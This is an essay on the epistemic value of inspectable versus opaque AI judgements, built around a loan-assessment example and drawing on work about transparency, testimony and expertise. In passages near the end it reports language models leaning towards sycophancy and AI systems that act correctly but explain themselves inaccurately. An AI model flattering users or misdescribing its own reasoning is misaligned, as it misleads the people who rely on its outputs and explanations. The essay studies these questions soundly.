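# The epistemic value of inspectable and opaque AI judgements

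## What makes an AI judgement inspectable or opaque?

Banks, hospitals and public authorities use software to judge people and cases. Some of these judgements come with grounds that a person can check, while others come with no grounds at all. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about how much this difference matters, and in particular about whether a tool that gives checkable grounds is worth having even if it makes more mistakes than one that gives none.

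Suppose a bank runs one loan application through two tools. The first prints its rule, which is to refuse applicants whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income. It also prints the applicant's monthly income of 2,300, her monthly debt payments of 1,000 and the resulting 43 per cent, and refuses the loan. The second tool prints only "approve". The applicant actually earns 3,200 a month, but a clerk swapped two digits. With the correct income, her debt payments are 31 per cent. If she would have repaid the loan, the first tool was wrong and the second was right. But anyone with her payslip can find the first tool's mistake, correct the income and apply the rule again. If the second tool misjudges the next applicant, nobody at the bank will be able to say why, and quite possibly nobody will notice.

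The first tool gave an *inspectable judgement*, an output that comes with enough of its grounds or workings for a person to check it and find where it went wrong. The second gave an *opaque judgement*, an output whose grounds and workings its user cannot examine. Either kind of judgement can be right or wrong.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspectable** | The tool prints the true income and approves; the loan officer can confirm each line. | The tool prints the swapped digits and refuses; the payslip exposes the mistake. |
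| **Opaque** | The tool prints "approve" for someone who would repay. | The tool prints "refuse" for the same person, and nothing on the screen gives the mistake away. |

Hardly anyone disputes that a judgement is best when it is inspectable and right, and worst when it is opaque and wrong. People disagree about whether an inspectable wrong judgement is better than an opaque right one. For a single loan applicant, the choice is fairly easy, since she wants the loan and the opaque tool gives it to her. It is harder for a bank choosing a tool for thousands of applicants, because every tool gets some answers right and some wrong, and a bank that finds the cause of one error may be able to prevent the next. The loan officer also has to act without knowing whether an answer is right, and can see only whether it came with reasons.

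A bank can sometimes choose an inspectable model and give up little accuracy. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes a credit-risk model built on data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The data had 23 features, each already meaningful to a human reader. According to the paper, most machine-learning methods perform almost equally well on data like this, including those that yield an *interpretable model*, one simple enough that a person can follow how its inputs produce its output. The argument concerns the cases where an inspectable model would be much less accurate.

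### Degrees and levels of opacity

Discussions of opacity usually start with a definition from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements. Most simulations are essentially opaque, since they involve more calculations than any human or group of humans could examine.

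The definition is strict, because ignorance of a single relevant element makes a process opaque. It is also unclear what the elements are. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) described this problem as a dilemma. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at one moment, a scientist can know them and the simulation is not opaque. If they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposed instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

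Treating opacity as a matter of degree fits the loan case better. The officer does not know how the first tool's program stores numbers, so under a strict enough definition even that tool is opaque to her, but she still knows enough to catch the swapped digits.

The errors a person can catch in an AI judgement depend on which part of the system they can see. Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguished three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and data used.

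A person can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew the algorithm but discovered coding errors, previously unknown in their field, when they computed the same model with two standard software packages and compared the results. Cosmic rays can flip stored bits in telescopes carried by balloons, and a scientist needs to know the state of the hardware and data in the particular run to pinpoint that fault. Someone who has a small neural network's input and learned weights can trace every artificial neuron's response to an image and still be unable to say why the network classified the image correctly.

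The first loan tool prints its algorithm and part of its run, but none of its code. The officer can find the swapped digits because they are a fault in the run; the rule alone would look sensible. If the clerk had typed the income correctly but a programmer had written 30 in the code where the rule has 40, the officer would see a refusal at 31 per cent that the printed rule does not allow. She would know that something had gone wrong between the rule and the output, but could not find the line of code responsible.

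*Locating an error* means finding which input, step or rule made a judgement wrong, not just learning that it is wrong. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, quoted in Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, complained that users of deep learning cannot do this, because when a system fails they do not know whether the fault is in the program, the method or a changed environment. An *audit* is an examination of a judgement or a tool to find errors and their causes. Some audits only count the errors.

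### What there is to inspect

A person can check an AI judgement by looking at how the tool works, at the reasons offered for the particular answer, or at the tool's *track record*, which is the measured share of its past outputs that were correct in stated conditions. People use "transparency" for all three, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

An interpretable model lets people see its actual workings. One demanding test, which Creel takes from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a human can take the inputs and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. She objects that following one path from input to output is not enough to make a whole model transparent, since that path may be the only simple one. An officer who has traced one refusal has inspected that judgement but has learned much less about how the tool treats everyone else.

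A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an opaque model's output produced afterwards by a separate method. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the common practice of creating a second model that is supposed to replicate most of the first model's behaviour. The explanation might report that people behind on their current credit are more likely to default on a new loan. LIME, a widely known post-hoc method, tests a system on inputs close to one case and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, without examining the system's internals. Creel discusses its use on medical software that reaches a diagnosis by weighing hundreds or thousands of tiny factors. The doctor gets a rationale that the diagnostic system never contained in readable form. A post-hoc explanation should therefore be classed with the reasons offered for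 an answer, though people often mistake it for a view of how the system works.

A *reasoning trace* is the intermediate text that a language model produces before its answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached that answer, but only experiments can establish whether it is one. A citation lets the reader check whether the source supports the claim, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the claim.

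Formal proofs are the extreme case, because every step follows by stated rules and a checker can confirm the result without knowing where the proof came from. This matters for mathematics done by AI. Schliesser (2026) observes in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* that the route by which the machine reached its answer may be unrecoverable, and somebody very skilled has to check the answer itself. But a proof can be too long for even that person to check. The proof of the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ) relied on a computer to show that more than 1,000 configurations have a certain property. Beisbart notes that no human could do the same by hand in a reasonable time. A machine can still check such a proof.

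Someone can consult a tool's track record without seeing how the tool works. If the second loan tool was right about 95 of the last 100 applicants, the officer has a reason to believe its "approve", though she can't tell whether it is wrong about this applicant. Humphreys concluded in 2004 that computational science must stop insisting on transparency, and Durán places his later position within reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it was produced by a process that mostly yields true beliefs. On that view, the tool's record may be all she needs to justify her belief, but it does not make the judgement inspectable.

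### Opaque to whom?

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that people use "opacity" both for a property of an AI system and for the situation of the human who faces it. Humphreys's definition is of the second kind, because it makes opacity relative to a person at a particular time. He gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Schliesser treats this kind of opacity as a practical question of whether the person who has to decide can survey the steps soon enough, and without using more resources than the benefit of the output justifies. An officer with ten minutes to decide cannot use a log that an engineer would need a month to work through.

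Whether people can inspect an AI judgement also depends on their access to the system. Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training to study the opacity that remains even for skilled users with full access. But secrecy and lack of training may be the main obstacles for the people whom a tool judges.

An Austrian case shows how an AI judgement can be opaque and what would make it inspectable. A mobile telephone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. When she asked how the assessment worked, the firm claimed this was a trade secret. A court-appointed expert then said the firm should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also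 wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after her assessment, so that the customer could verify the firm's account.

That list is good for an auditor. But in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy a customer's right to an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied. The Court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company must show any material it considers a trade secret to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

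A company can publish its code and still leave the tool opaque to the person it judges, and the same score can be inspectable to a judge with an expert at hand and opaque to the customer. *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as an ideal, warns that being able to see a system is not the same as knowing how it works. The short explanation that the Court suggested might tell a customer that a higher income would have changed her score. That is enough for her to contest a wrong income figure, but an engineer looking for a bug needs much more.

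### Faithful reasons, sound reasons and reliance

The reasons an AI displays can be unfaithful or unsound. They are *faithful* if they report what actually produced the output, and *sound* if they support the answer, whatever produced it.

In the Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet's explanation appears to have been unfaithful. The company told the customer that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. According to the Court of Justice's judgment, the Vienna court that referred the case saw clear indications that the company's information was contrary to the facts.

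An explanation can be faithful to the model without giving a sound reason for its answer. Durán describes an image classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because it relied on the snow in the background. The explanation "wolf, because of the snow" would be faithful, but snow is a bad reason for that answer. An explanation can also be sound but unfaithful, as when a loan tool shows heavy debts as the reason, which do make default more likely, although the model's output depended on the applicant's postcode. An applicant who wants to know whether she is a bad risk needs sound reasons, while an auditor trying to repair the model needs faithful ones.

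A tool's reasons can't improve a decision if the user ignores them. *Overreliance* is accepting a tool's wrong outputs, and *underreliance* is rejecting its right ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers on the subject and found that researchers use different methods to count them. Suppose a loan officer is inclined to refuse an applicant who would have repaid, the tool then outputs "refuse", and she refuses. The older method counts this as overreliance. A newer one, introduced in 2023, excludes the case because nobody can tell whether she followed the tool or merely agreed with it.

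Two simpler measures do not take influence into account. The *agreement rate*, *a*, is the share of a tool's right answers that users keep. The *recovery rate*, *r*, is the share of its wrong answers that users replace with the right one. If a tool judges 80 of 100 applications correctly and officers keep 72 of those 80 answers, *a* is 0.9. If they correct 5 of the 20 wrong answers, *r* is 0.25. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one. In diagnosis, a doctor can rightly reject "flu" but choose another illness that the patient does not have. The doctor has then avoided overreliance, but *r* does not increase.

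## Is a correct answer worth less when nobody can say why it is correct?

A loan officer who accepts a correct "approve" has made the right decision, even if nobody can say why it was right, and it is hard to see what else she could want. The puzzle goes back to Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Socrates imagines one man who knows the road to Larissa and another who has never been there but has the right opinion about which road it is. Meno agrees that the second man would guide others there just as well. He then wonders why anyone values knowledge more than true opinion, a question philosophers call the Meno problem.

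Socrates answers with a legend about the sculptor Daedalus, whose statues would run away unless their owner fastened them. He suggests that true opinions are as useful as knowledge while they stay, but that they tend to run away until a person ties them down with "causal reasoning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates this with a road that at first seems to lead the wrong way. A traveller who has only a true opinion about the route may lose confidence and turn back, while one who knows the road is more likely to keep going.

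The same thing could happen at the bank if a colleague mentions that the applicant has a second credit card. If the officer can see that the tool counted the card's payments and still arrived at 31 per cent, she has a reason to stand by the approval. If she sees only the word "approve", she can't tell whether the tool knew about the card, and she may reverse a correct decision. Applied to AI tools, Socrates' point is that visible reasons should raise the agreement rate. But a good track record might be just as effective in keeping her from changing her mind. Reasons can also make people hold on to a false opinion, a danger that Socrates does not discuss here.

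### The swamping problem

Socrates gives no reason to think less of a true opinion while it lasts. Linda Zagzebski sharpened this difficulty in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003). A reliable espresso machine is good because espresso is good, but a reliably dripping tap is not good at all. Yet a good cup of espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine, and Zagzebski argued that a true belief likewise gains nothing from the reliability of its source.

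This is the swamping problem, so called because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, set out the argument before replying to it:

1. Knowledge is true belief that a reliable process produced.
2. If a belief is true, the fact that a reliable process produced it does not make it more valuable.
3. So knowledge is no more valuable than a true belief that an unreliable process produced.

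Step 1 is a simple form of reliabilism. Step 2 needs the further assumption that getting true beliefs is all that matters in inquiry, which Goldman and Olsson call veritism.

Suppose an opaque tool with an excellent record outputs "approve" for someone who will repay. By this argument, the tool's record adds nothing to the value of that answer, and a coin toss that came out as "approve" would have served the bank equally well in this case.

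The argument also applies to inspectable tools. If the printed income and debts are worth having only because they make a right answer more likely, they add no value once the answer is right. Zagzebski made this objection to the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who valued justification as a means to truth. She argued that it makes no difference whether the believer has access to the justification. So anyone who thinks a correct opaque answer is worth less has to name something that reasons provide besides a better chance of being correct.

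Zagzebski herself suggests that someone who reaches the truth through her own careful thinking, out of love of truth, deserves credit for it. She thinks believing is more like acting than like a machine producing coffee, and a good motive can make an act better. An officer who works through the figures could earn some of this credit, while one who copies down "approve" earns very little. Still, a bank has no obvious reason to care whether its officers earn this credit, and the applicant has even less reason to care.

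In *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge* (2012), Julien Dutant rejects the idea that knowledge is better than merely true belief. He argues that people who hold it confuse value with expected value. If a right answer is worth 100 to the bank and a wrong one nothing, an answer from a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time has an expected value of 95 before anyone knows whether the applicant will repay. A coin toss has an expected value of 50. But if both turn out to be right, each answer is worth 100.

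This makes the problem much less puzzling in practice. The officer has to choose a source before she knows which answers are right, so reliability matters to her choice, and so do reasons if they help her tell good answers from bad ones.

### Does a right answer promise more right answers?

Goldman and Olsson argue that knowledge is worth more than true belief alone because it makes future true beliefs more likely. They imagine a driver who must choose correctly at two forks to reach Larissa on time, with only a satellite navigation system to help her. The system is reliable in one case, and in the other it is unreliable but happens to be right at the first fork. She has a true belief about the first fork in both cases, but the reliable system is more likely to be right at the second. If it is right 95 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 50 per cent, those are also her chances of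 good advice there.

Two of their other examples help show why this avoids counting the same value twice. Someone who keeps gold in a bank does not become richer by also having a certificate for it, but someone who has a thousand dollars does gain from a lottery ticket that might win her another thousand. On this reply, reliability is like the lottery ticket because it offers a chance of further truths.

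The reply depends on four conditions. Similar problems must come up again, the same method must still be available, the person must be inclined to reuse a method that has caused no trouble, and a method that is reliable in one situation must tend to be reliable in similar ones. Goldman and Olsson accept that these conditions sometimes fail, and that knowledge then lacks this extra value. They compare the claim that knowledge is better to the claim that birds fly, which is true even though a bird with oil on its feathers may not be able to. A bank with thousands of applicants easily meets the conditions, but a patient deciding about an operation she will face only once does not.

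The reply is just as good if the driver cannot see how the navigation system works. If an opaque loan tool is right 95 times in 100 and an inspectable one 85 times, the reply favours the opaque tool. It would favour the inspectable tool only if seeing how that tool works led to more true beliefs later on.

An explanation might make a correct answer worth more by showing the user when to stop relying on the tool. The driver with the unreliable system had no trouble at the first fork either, so she will probably trust it at the second. She can't tell from a bare "turn right" which system she has. If the screen showed a map drawn before the road was rebuilt, she might realise that something was wrong. But tests at a hundred known junctions would also expose a bad system without anyone having to look inside it.

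An inspectable tool has a clearer advantage when the next case is unlike those it was tested on. A loan officer who can see that a tool uses last month's income will expect it to misjudge a farmer who is paid once a year, after the harvest. She could not learn this from knowing only that the tool was right about 95 per cent of salaried applicants. The bank may also be able to repair an inspectable tool, though the value of this depends on how often its staff find the faults.

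The reply itself has a difficulty. The driver's better prospects at the second fork come from having a good navigation system, and she would have the same prospects if she had looked out of the window and recognised the first turning. It is therefore not obvious that the value belongs to her knowledge about the first fork. Another critic, Christoph Jäger, questioned whether the reply was compatible with externalism, the family of views that includes reliabilism. Olsson and Jönsson (2011), in *Kinds of Learning and the Likelihood of Future True Beliefs*, granted that some of his concerns were legitimate but denied that they made the solution less plausible.

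Goldman prefers a different solution, which he and Olsson offer in the same paper. People first value a kind of thing for what it usually brings, and later come to value it for its own sake. For instance, they admire good motives even when no good deed follows. Similarly, people may have come to value reliable ways of forming beliefs independently of the truths these produce. Goldman and Olsson admit that this doesn't happen with everything useful, since relief from a headache is no better because an aspirin caused it.

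A similar habit could explain why people feel that a right answer is better when it comes with reasons, since good reasons and right answers often go together. But explaining the feeling doesn't show that a bank should give up accuracy to satisfy it.

### Understanding

Philosophers writing about opaque models distinguish worries about trust from worries about understanding. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which discusses both in astrophysics, points out that scientists can establish trust in a method without understanding how it works. If tests can establish trust, the better argument for having reasons may be that they help us understand.

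Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that understanding is more valuable than knowledge and that epistemologists should focus on it instead. On his account, understanding a subject means grasping how pieces of information about it explain and support one another, which a student can fail to do even after memorising a page of facts.

Alison Hills describes the grasp involved in understanding as a kind of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates her view with someone who accepts on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how the two claims are connected. If she understood the connection, she could draw further conclusions from it. Other writers on understanding describe a car mechanic who can make sense of an engine she has never seen and predict what will happen if one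 part changes.

The loan officer can do some of this with the inspectable tool. The applicant pays 1,000 a month towards her debts and the limit is 40 per cent of her income, so the tool will approve her on any income of 2,500 or more. On her true income of 3,200, she could carry payments of up to 1,280. The officer can work this out without running the tool again. With the opaque tool, the officer could find the same limits only by trying one set of figures after another, if the bank let her.

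So far, however, she understands only the rule itself. The philosopher John Greco distinguishes what a person understands from the representation that helps her understand it. A good map of Manhattan helps someone understand how the streets are laid out, which is different from studying the map's colours and lettering. Likewise, the 40 per cent rule can help the officer understand why people default, but only if heavy debt payments really do contribute to default.

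Some philosophers doubt that understanding is anything special. Kareem Khalifa thinks the abilities it involves are the ordinary ones scientists use to test explanations. Berit Brogaard objects that Kvanvig compares understanding a whole subject with knowing single facts, when knowing a whole subject also requires coherent beliefs. Even if they are right, the officer still lacks something when she uses the opaque tool, though it is simply more knowledge.

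How much the loan officer loses when she can't explain a correct forecast depends on what understanding is for. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo says in Edge's *Learning By Thinking* that people explain past events because it helps them predict and intervene later. If the officer only needs to predict, an opaque tool that predicts better than she does makes her understanding less useful. But if she wants to prevent a default, she can't learn from a correct forecast whether a smaller loan would do so.

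Understanding is much of the purpose of mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours (*Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, The Straits Times, 2026). Three days later, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in the subject, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They wrote that a famous solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, and that mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching it. They feared that a flood of "true/false" statements could damage that process.

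Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed about the goal but not about the danger. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argued that interpreting an AI system's output may take many mathematicians, as some human proofs already do. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, ran to thousands of pages, more than any individual could fully absorb. In his view, understanding can come after a correct answer. That is plausible for a proof, which people can study, but a bare "true" would give them almost nothing to start from.

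### Can a wrong judgement give understanding?

It is harder to defend the claim that a wrong judgement gives understanding because its grounds are visible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* recounts Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who believes that an arsonist burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. It seems plain that he does not understand why it burned down. He could give a coherent account of the fire, answer questions about it and say what he thought would have prevented it, but his account and answers would be wrong.

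The officer who reads "43 per cent" and never looks at the payslip is in much the same position. She can explain the refusal, vary the figures and say what would change the result. But she wrongly believes the applicant is overstretched. So being able to use an explanation in these ways is not enough for understanding if the explanation is wrong.

Catherine Elgin gives the best-known argument that people can understand a subject even when some of their beliefs about it are false. In *An Anatomy of Understanding* (2023), she argues that understanding a subject cannot consist only of true beliefs, because science provides understanding through models, idealisations and distortions. In earlier work she pointed to Copernicus, whose theory was a major advance in understanding over Ptolemy's even though it wrongly held that the earth travels round the sun in a circle.

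Pritchard replies that scientists can use an idealisation without believing it. They know that no real gas obeys the ideal gas law exactly, and someone who took the law as a literal description would understand gases less well. *The truth about better understanding?* also criticises Elgin's arguments and defends a theory on which understanding strictly requires truth.

Even if Elgin is right, her examples apply to only some wrong judgements. Copernicus was wrong about the shape of the earth's orbit but right that the earth goes round the sun. The 40 per cent rule may be a useful falsehood of this kind, since nobody supposes that people suddenly start to default at 40 per cent. An officer who treats it as a rule of thumb can learn something about debt even from a case it gets wrong. The swapped digits are a plain mistake about one applicant's income, and the officer learns nothing about the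 applicant from them until someone finds the mistake. Once the officer has checked the payslip, she understands why the tool refused the loan, but by then she has rejected its judgement, and her understanding comes from the correction.

An officer who reads an AI's reasons for a judgement may only feel that she understands it. The philosopher Carl Hempel warned that a poor explanation can satisfy the person who asked for it, and Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter achieves lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. In this respect a wrong inspectable judgement can be worse than a wrong opaque one, because an officer who sees only "refuse" at least knows that she doesn't know why.

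Language models can easily produce a feeling of understanding, because they write fluent explanations whether or not the explanations are right. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "epistemia" when plausible language replaces evaluating a claim, and argues that this condition persists even when the model's statements are accurate. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes AI systems that take correct actions but explain them incorrectly, and treats this as a form of luck. Luck may be the wrong word if a system is repeatedly right, since something must be reliably producing the right actions, even if the explanation misdescribes it. A user would have good reason to rely on such a system's next answer, but no good reason to use its explanation to work out the answer herself.

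## Can we know something on the word of a source we cannot check?

People constantly rely on sources they can't check. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or last night's football comes from other people. Philosophers use "testimony" to mean anything people are told, not just evidence in court. If a patient can know that a drug works because her doctor told her so, perhaps a loan officer can know that an applicant will repay because a reliable tool printed "approve".

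The standard accounts of when a hearer may believe a report come from two eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers, David Hume and Thomas Reid. Hume thought no kind of reasoning "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from what others report (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). But on the usual reading, he held that a report needs independent support from perception, memory and inductive inference (O'Brien 2020, *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*). The hearer believes it because she has found such reports to be true. Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe one another, so a hearer may accept a report unless she has a reason to doubt it.

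The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes problems for both Hume's view and Reid's. Nobody has personally checked enough reports to establish that testimony in general is reliable, and anyone who checks one person's word against another's is still relying on testimony. Some of Hume's modern followers require only reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. But a three-year-old seems to learn from her parents even though she has hardly any such reasons to trust them. Reid's view, on the other hand, may license gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone finding a notebook dropped by aliens, with an account in what looks like English of tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the account, but it would be odd to believe it.

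A new AI tool is more like the notebook than like a parent. Reid based the presumption of trust on human nature, and a loan tool has no natural disposition to tell the truth. The fact that language models learned from human writing may not justify extending the presumption to them, since some of that writing was fiction and advertising.

Hume's stricter view requires the loan officer to have evidence that the tool is reliable, but it doesn't require her to see the tool's grounds. A record of 95 right answers in 100 would be evidence of reliability. So neither philosopher's account rules out knowledge from an opaque judgement.

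### Experts whose reasons we cannot assess

John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that much of our knowledge has to rest on the word of sources we cannot check. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he had the evidence for neither, and he suspected that he lacked the mathematical ability ever to have it for relativity. He thought a layperson can have good reason to believe an expert even when she has not done the research, could not do it, cannot assess the results and may not even understand them, provided she has good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons. If she could not, he pointed out, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be.

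Scientists also rely on sources they cannot check. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years making and improving equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the group knows something that none of its members knows.

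Hardwig also concluded that a rational layperson usually ought not to make up her own mind on an expert question. She can raise objections, but only the experts are competent to judge them. He allows her to refuse to defer if she has grounds to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues.

Hardwig also required that a chain of people relying on one another's word end with someone who has the evidence. The officer using an opaque loan tool relies on the bank's testing department, which may rely on the company that sold the tool. The people at the end of that chain have evidence that the tool is usually right, but nobody has the particular reasons for thinking that this applicant will repay.

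Hardwig held that an expert's word gives the layperson no evidence for the claim itself, only evidence that the expert knows what he is talking about. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this view but keeps Hardwig's idea that experts depend on one another. There is good reason to reject it, because experts take much of their own information from other experts, and if nobody's word were evidence, they would lack evidence too. And if a reliable person's word is evidence for what she says, it is hard to see why a reliable tool's output should not be.

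### Five ways to choose an expert

Hardwig described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) replied that a novice who hears two experts disagree can often find good reasons to trust one more than the other, without becoming an expert herself. He discussed five kinds of evidence she could use, and AI tools supply some of them much better than others.

A novice listening to two experts argue usually can't judge their technical premises, but she may notice that one answers every objection while the other doesn't. Goldman thought this could be a sign of greater expertise, though he warned that quick, smooth answers may show only that someone is a practised debater. The novice can't look for this sign in an opaque tool, which offers no arguments. A language model offers many, but it can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, so she learns less from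 the fact that it has a reply.

More detail won't necessarily help her. The dissertation *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust* describes a physician explaining how she chose the doses and timings of a cancer treatment. If the explanation is detailed enough to prove her choices right, the patient probably lacks the training to see that. The loan officer could catch the swapped digits because comparing a payslip with a screen takes no expertise.

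The novice can also count how many other experts agree. Goldman showed that this count may mean very little, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose that 20 per cent of loan applicants would default, and that a tool outputs "refuse" for 80 per cent of the applicants who would default and 20 per cent of those who would not. A refusal is then four times as likely for an applicant who would default as for one who would not, so it raises the probability of default from 20 to 50 per cent. If a second tool has the same error rates and makes its errors independently, its agreement raises the probability to 80 per cent. If the second tool copies the first, the probability stays at 50 per cent. Agreement adds evidence only if the second source is more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong. Two AI tools that learned from the same data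 may well make the same mistakes, and a user who sees only their outputs cannot tell whether they do.

Degrees and licences are evidence of expertise because they record other experts' appraisals. Goldman assumed that examiners pass candidates who have mastered both a field's accepted facts and its methods. Someone who certifies an opaque AI tool can likewise test its answers, but can't establish that it reached them by a method the profession would accept.

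Goldman's fourth kind of evidence concerns interests and biases. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The company selling a loan tool has interests, even though the tool itself has none, so the officer should ask who paid for the tests. Language models can also be biased towards pleasing the user, which is known as sycophancy. Ian Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) lists sycophancy among the things that affect whether people are justified in relying on these models.

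Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. She can use them even if she couldn't have answered the questions herself, because anybody may later be able to check an answer that only experts can give today. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that he has some special way of knowing.

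AI tools do best when we judge sources by their track records. A bank can test a tool on ten thousand old applications in an afternoon, and few human experts have ever been tested so extensively. But the old files contain little evidence about wrongful refusals, because applicants whom the bank refused never had the chance to repay. So even if the tool has an excellent record on the loans the bank made, its accuracy on the applications the bank refused may be almost unknown.

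### Setting one's own reasons aside

Once the officer has concluded that the tool is better than she is, she has to decide what to do with her own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has argued that an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons about the matter, not simply be added to them. Bell notes that AI now raises the same question of whether a user should weigh an output along with everything else she knows or let it replace her own reasons.

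Arithmetic gives the claim some support. Suppose the tool judges 95 of every 100 applicants correctly, and the officer, working alone, judges 80 correctly. She will get 95 right if she always follows the tool, but only 80 if she overrules it whenever she disagrees.

The obvious objection is that someone who has set all her own reasons aside can't notice when the authority is badly wrong. If the tool outputs "approve" for an applicant who the officer knows has died, she should not approve the loan. A defender of Zagzebski could say that the tool is no authority on that case. But the officer needs her own knowledge to see that, so she cannot have set all of it aside. The claim also helps little when two authorities disagree. An alternative is to treat experts as advisers. Their opinions are then strong evidence, but other evidence can still outweigh them.

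Advice of this kind is consistent with the arithmetic. On a yes-or-no question, the officer improves on the tool if she overrules it only in a group of cases where it is wrong more than half the time. She doesn't have to be more accurate than the tool overall, but she needs a way to identify those cases. A refusal based on swapped digits is a good candidate for overruling, but one that merely feels wrong to her probably isn't, given her own record.

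### Is an AI output testimony or an instrument reading?

People rely on a thermometer without asking it for reasons or calling it an authority. If an AI output is like a thermometer reading, much of the philosophy of testimony may not apply to it. Ernest Sosa, one of Reid's modern successors, discussed instruments and testimony together in a 2006 chapter, "Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial".

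Most definitions of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something. Bell presumes that present AI systems have no intentions and calls their outputs "pseudotestimony". He still recommends treating the systems as if they were human testifiers when the comparison helps to answer a question, much as scientists use a model that resembles its target only in some respects. This seems sensible, and anyone who applies Goldman's list to a loan tool does roughly the same. But the comparison has to hold in the relevant respect, and Eamon Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that for deep learning it does not. He thinks the comparison with instruments fails too.

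Some instruments depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle knocks an electron loose in a gas, and that electron frees more until there is a measurable charge. Users do not need to understand the process. Astronomers in the seventeenth century did not know why their lenses magnified, but they could establish by trial when a telescope worked, and then rely on light to behave the same way each time. A computer simulation depends on theory instead. No scientist can check every calculation, but scientists know which equations the program solves and why its method of approximation is a good one.

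According to Duede, a trained neural network has neither kind of support. It turns input into output using a mathematical function that it learned from data. Engineers can read every number in that function, but they can't say what general rules it follows or where those rules stop working. Unlike a thermometer, whose mercury expands the same way in every hospital, a network that reads scans well in one hospital may do badly in another.

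The comparison with experts fails for a different reason. A physicist can accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because there is a proof and other mathematicians have examined it. Duede argues that even if a network has something like reasons, nobody can examine them. He still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but that philosophers have yet to explain what justifies them.

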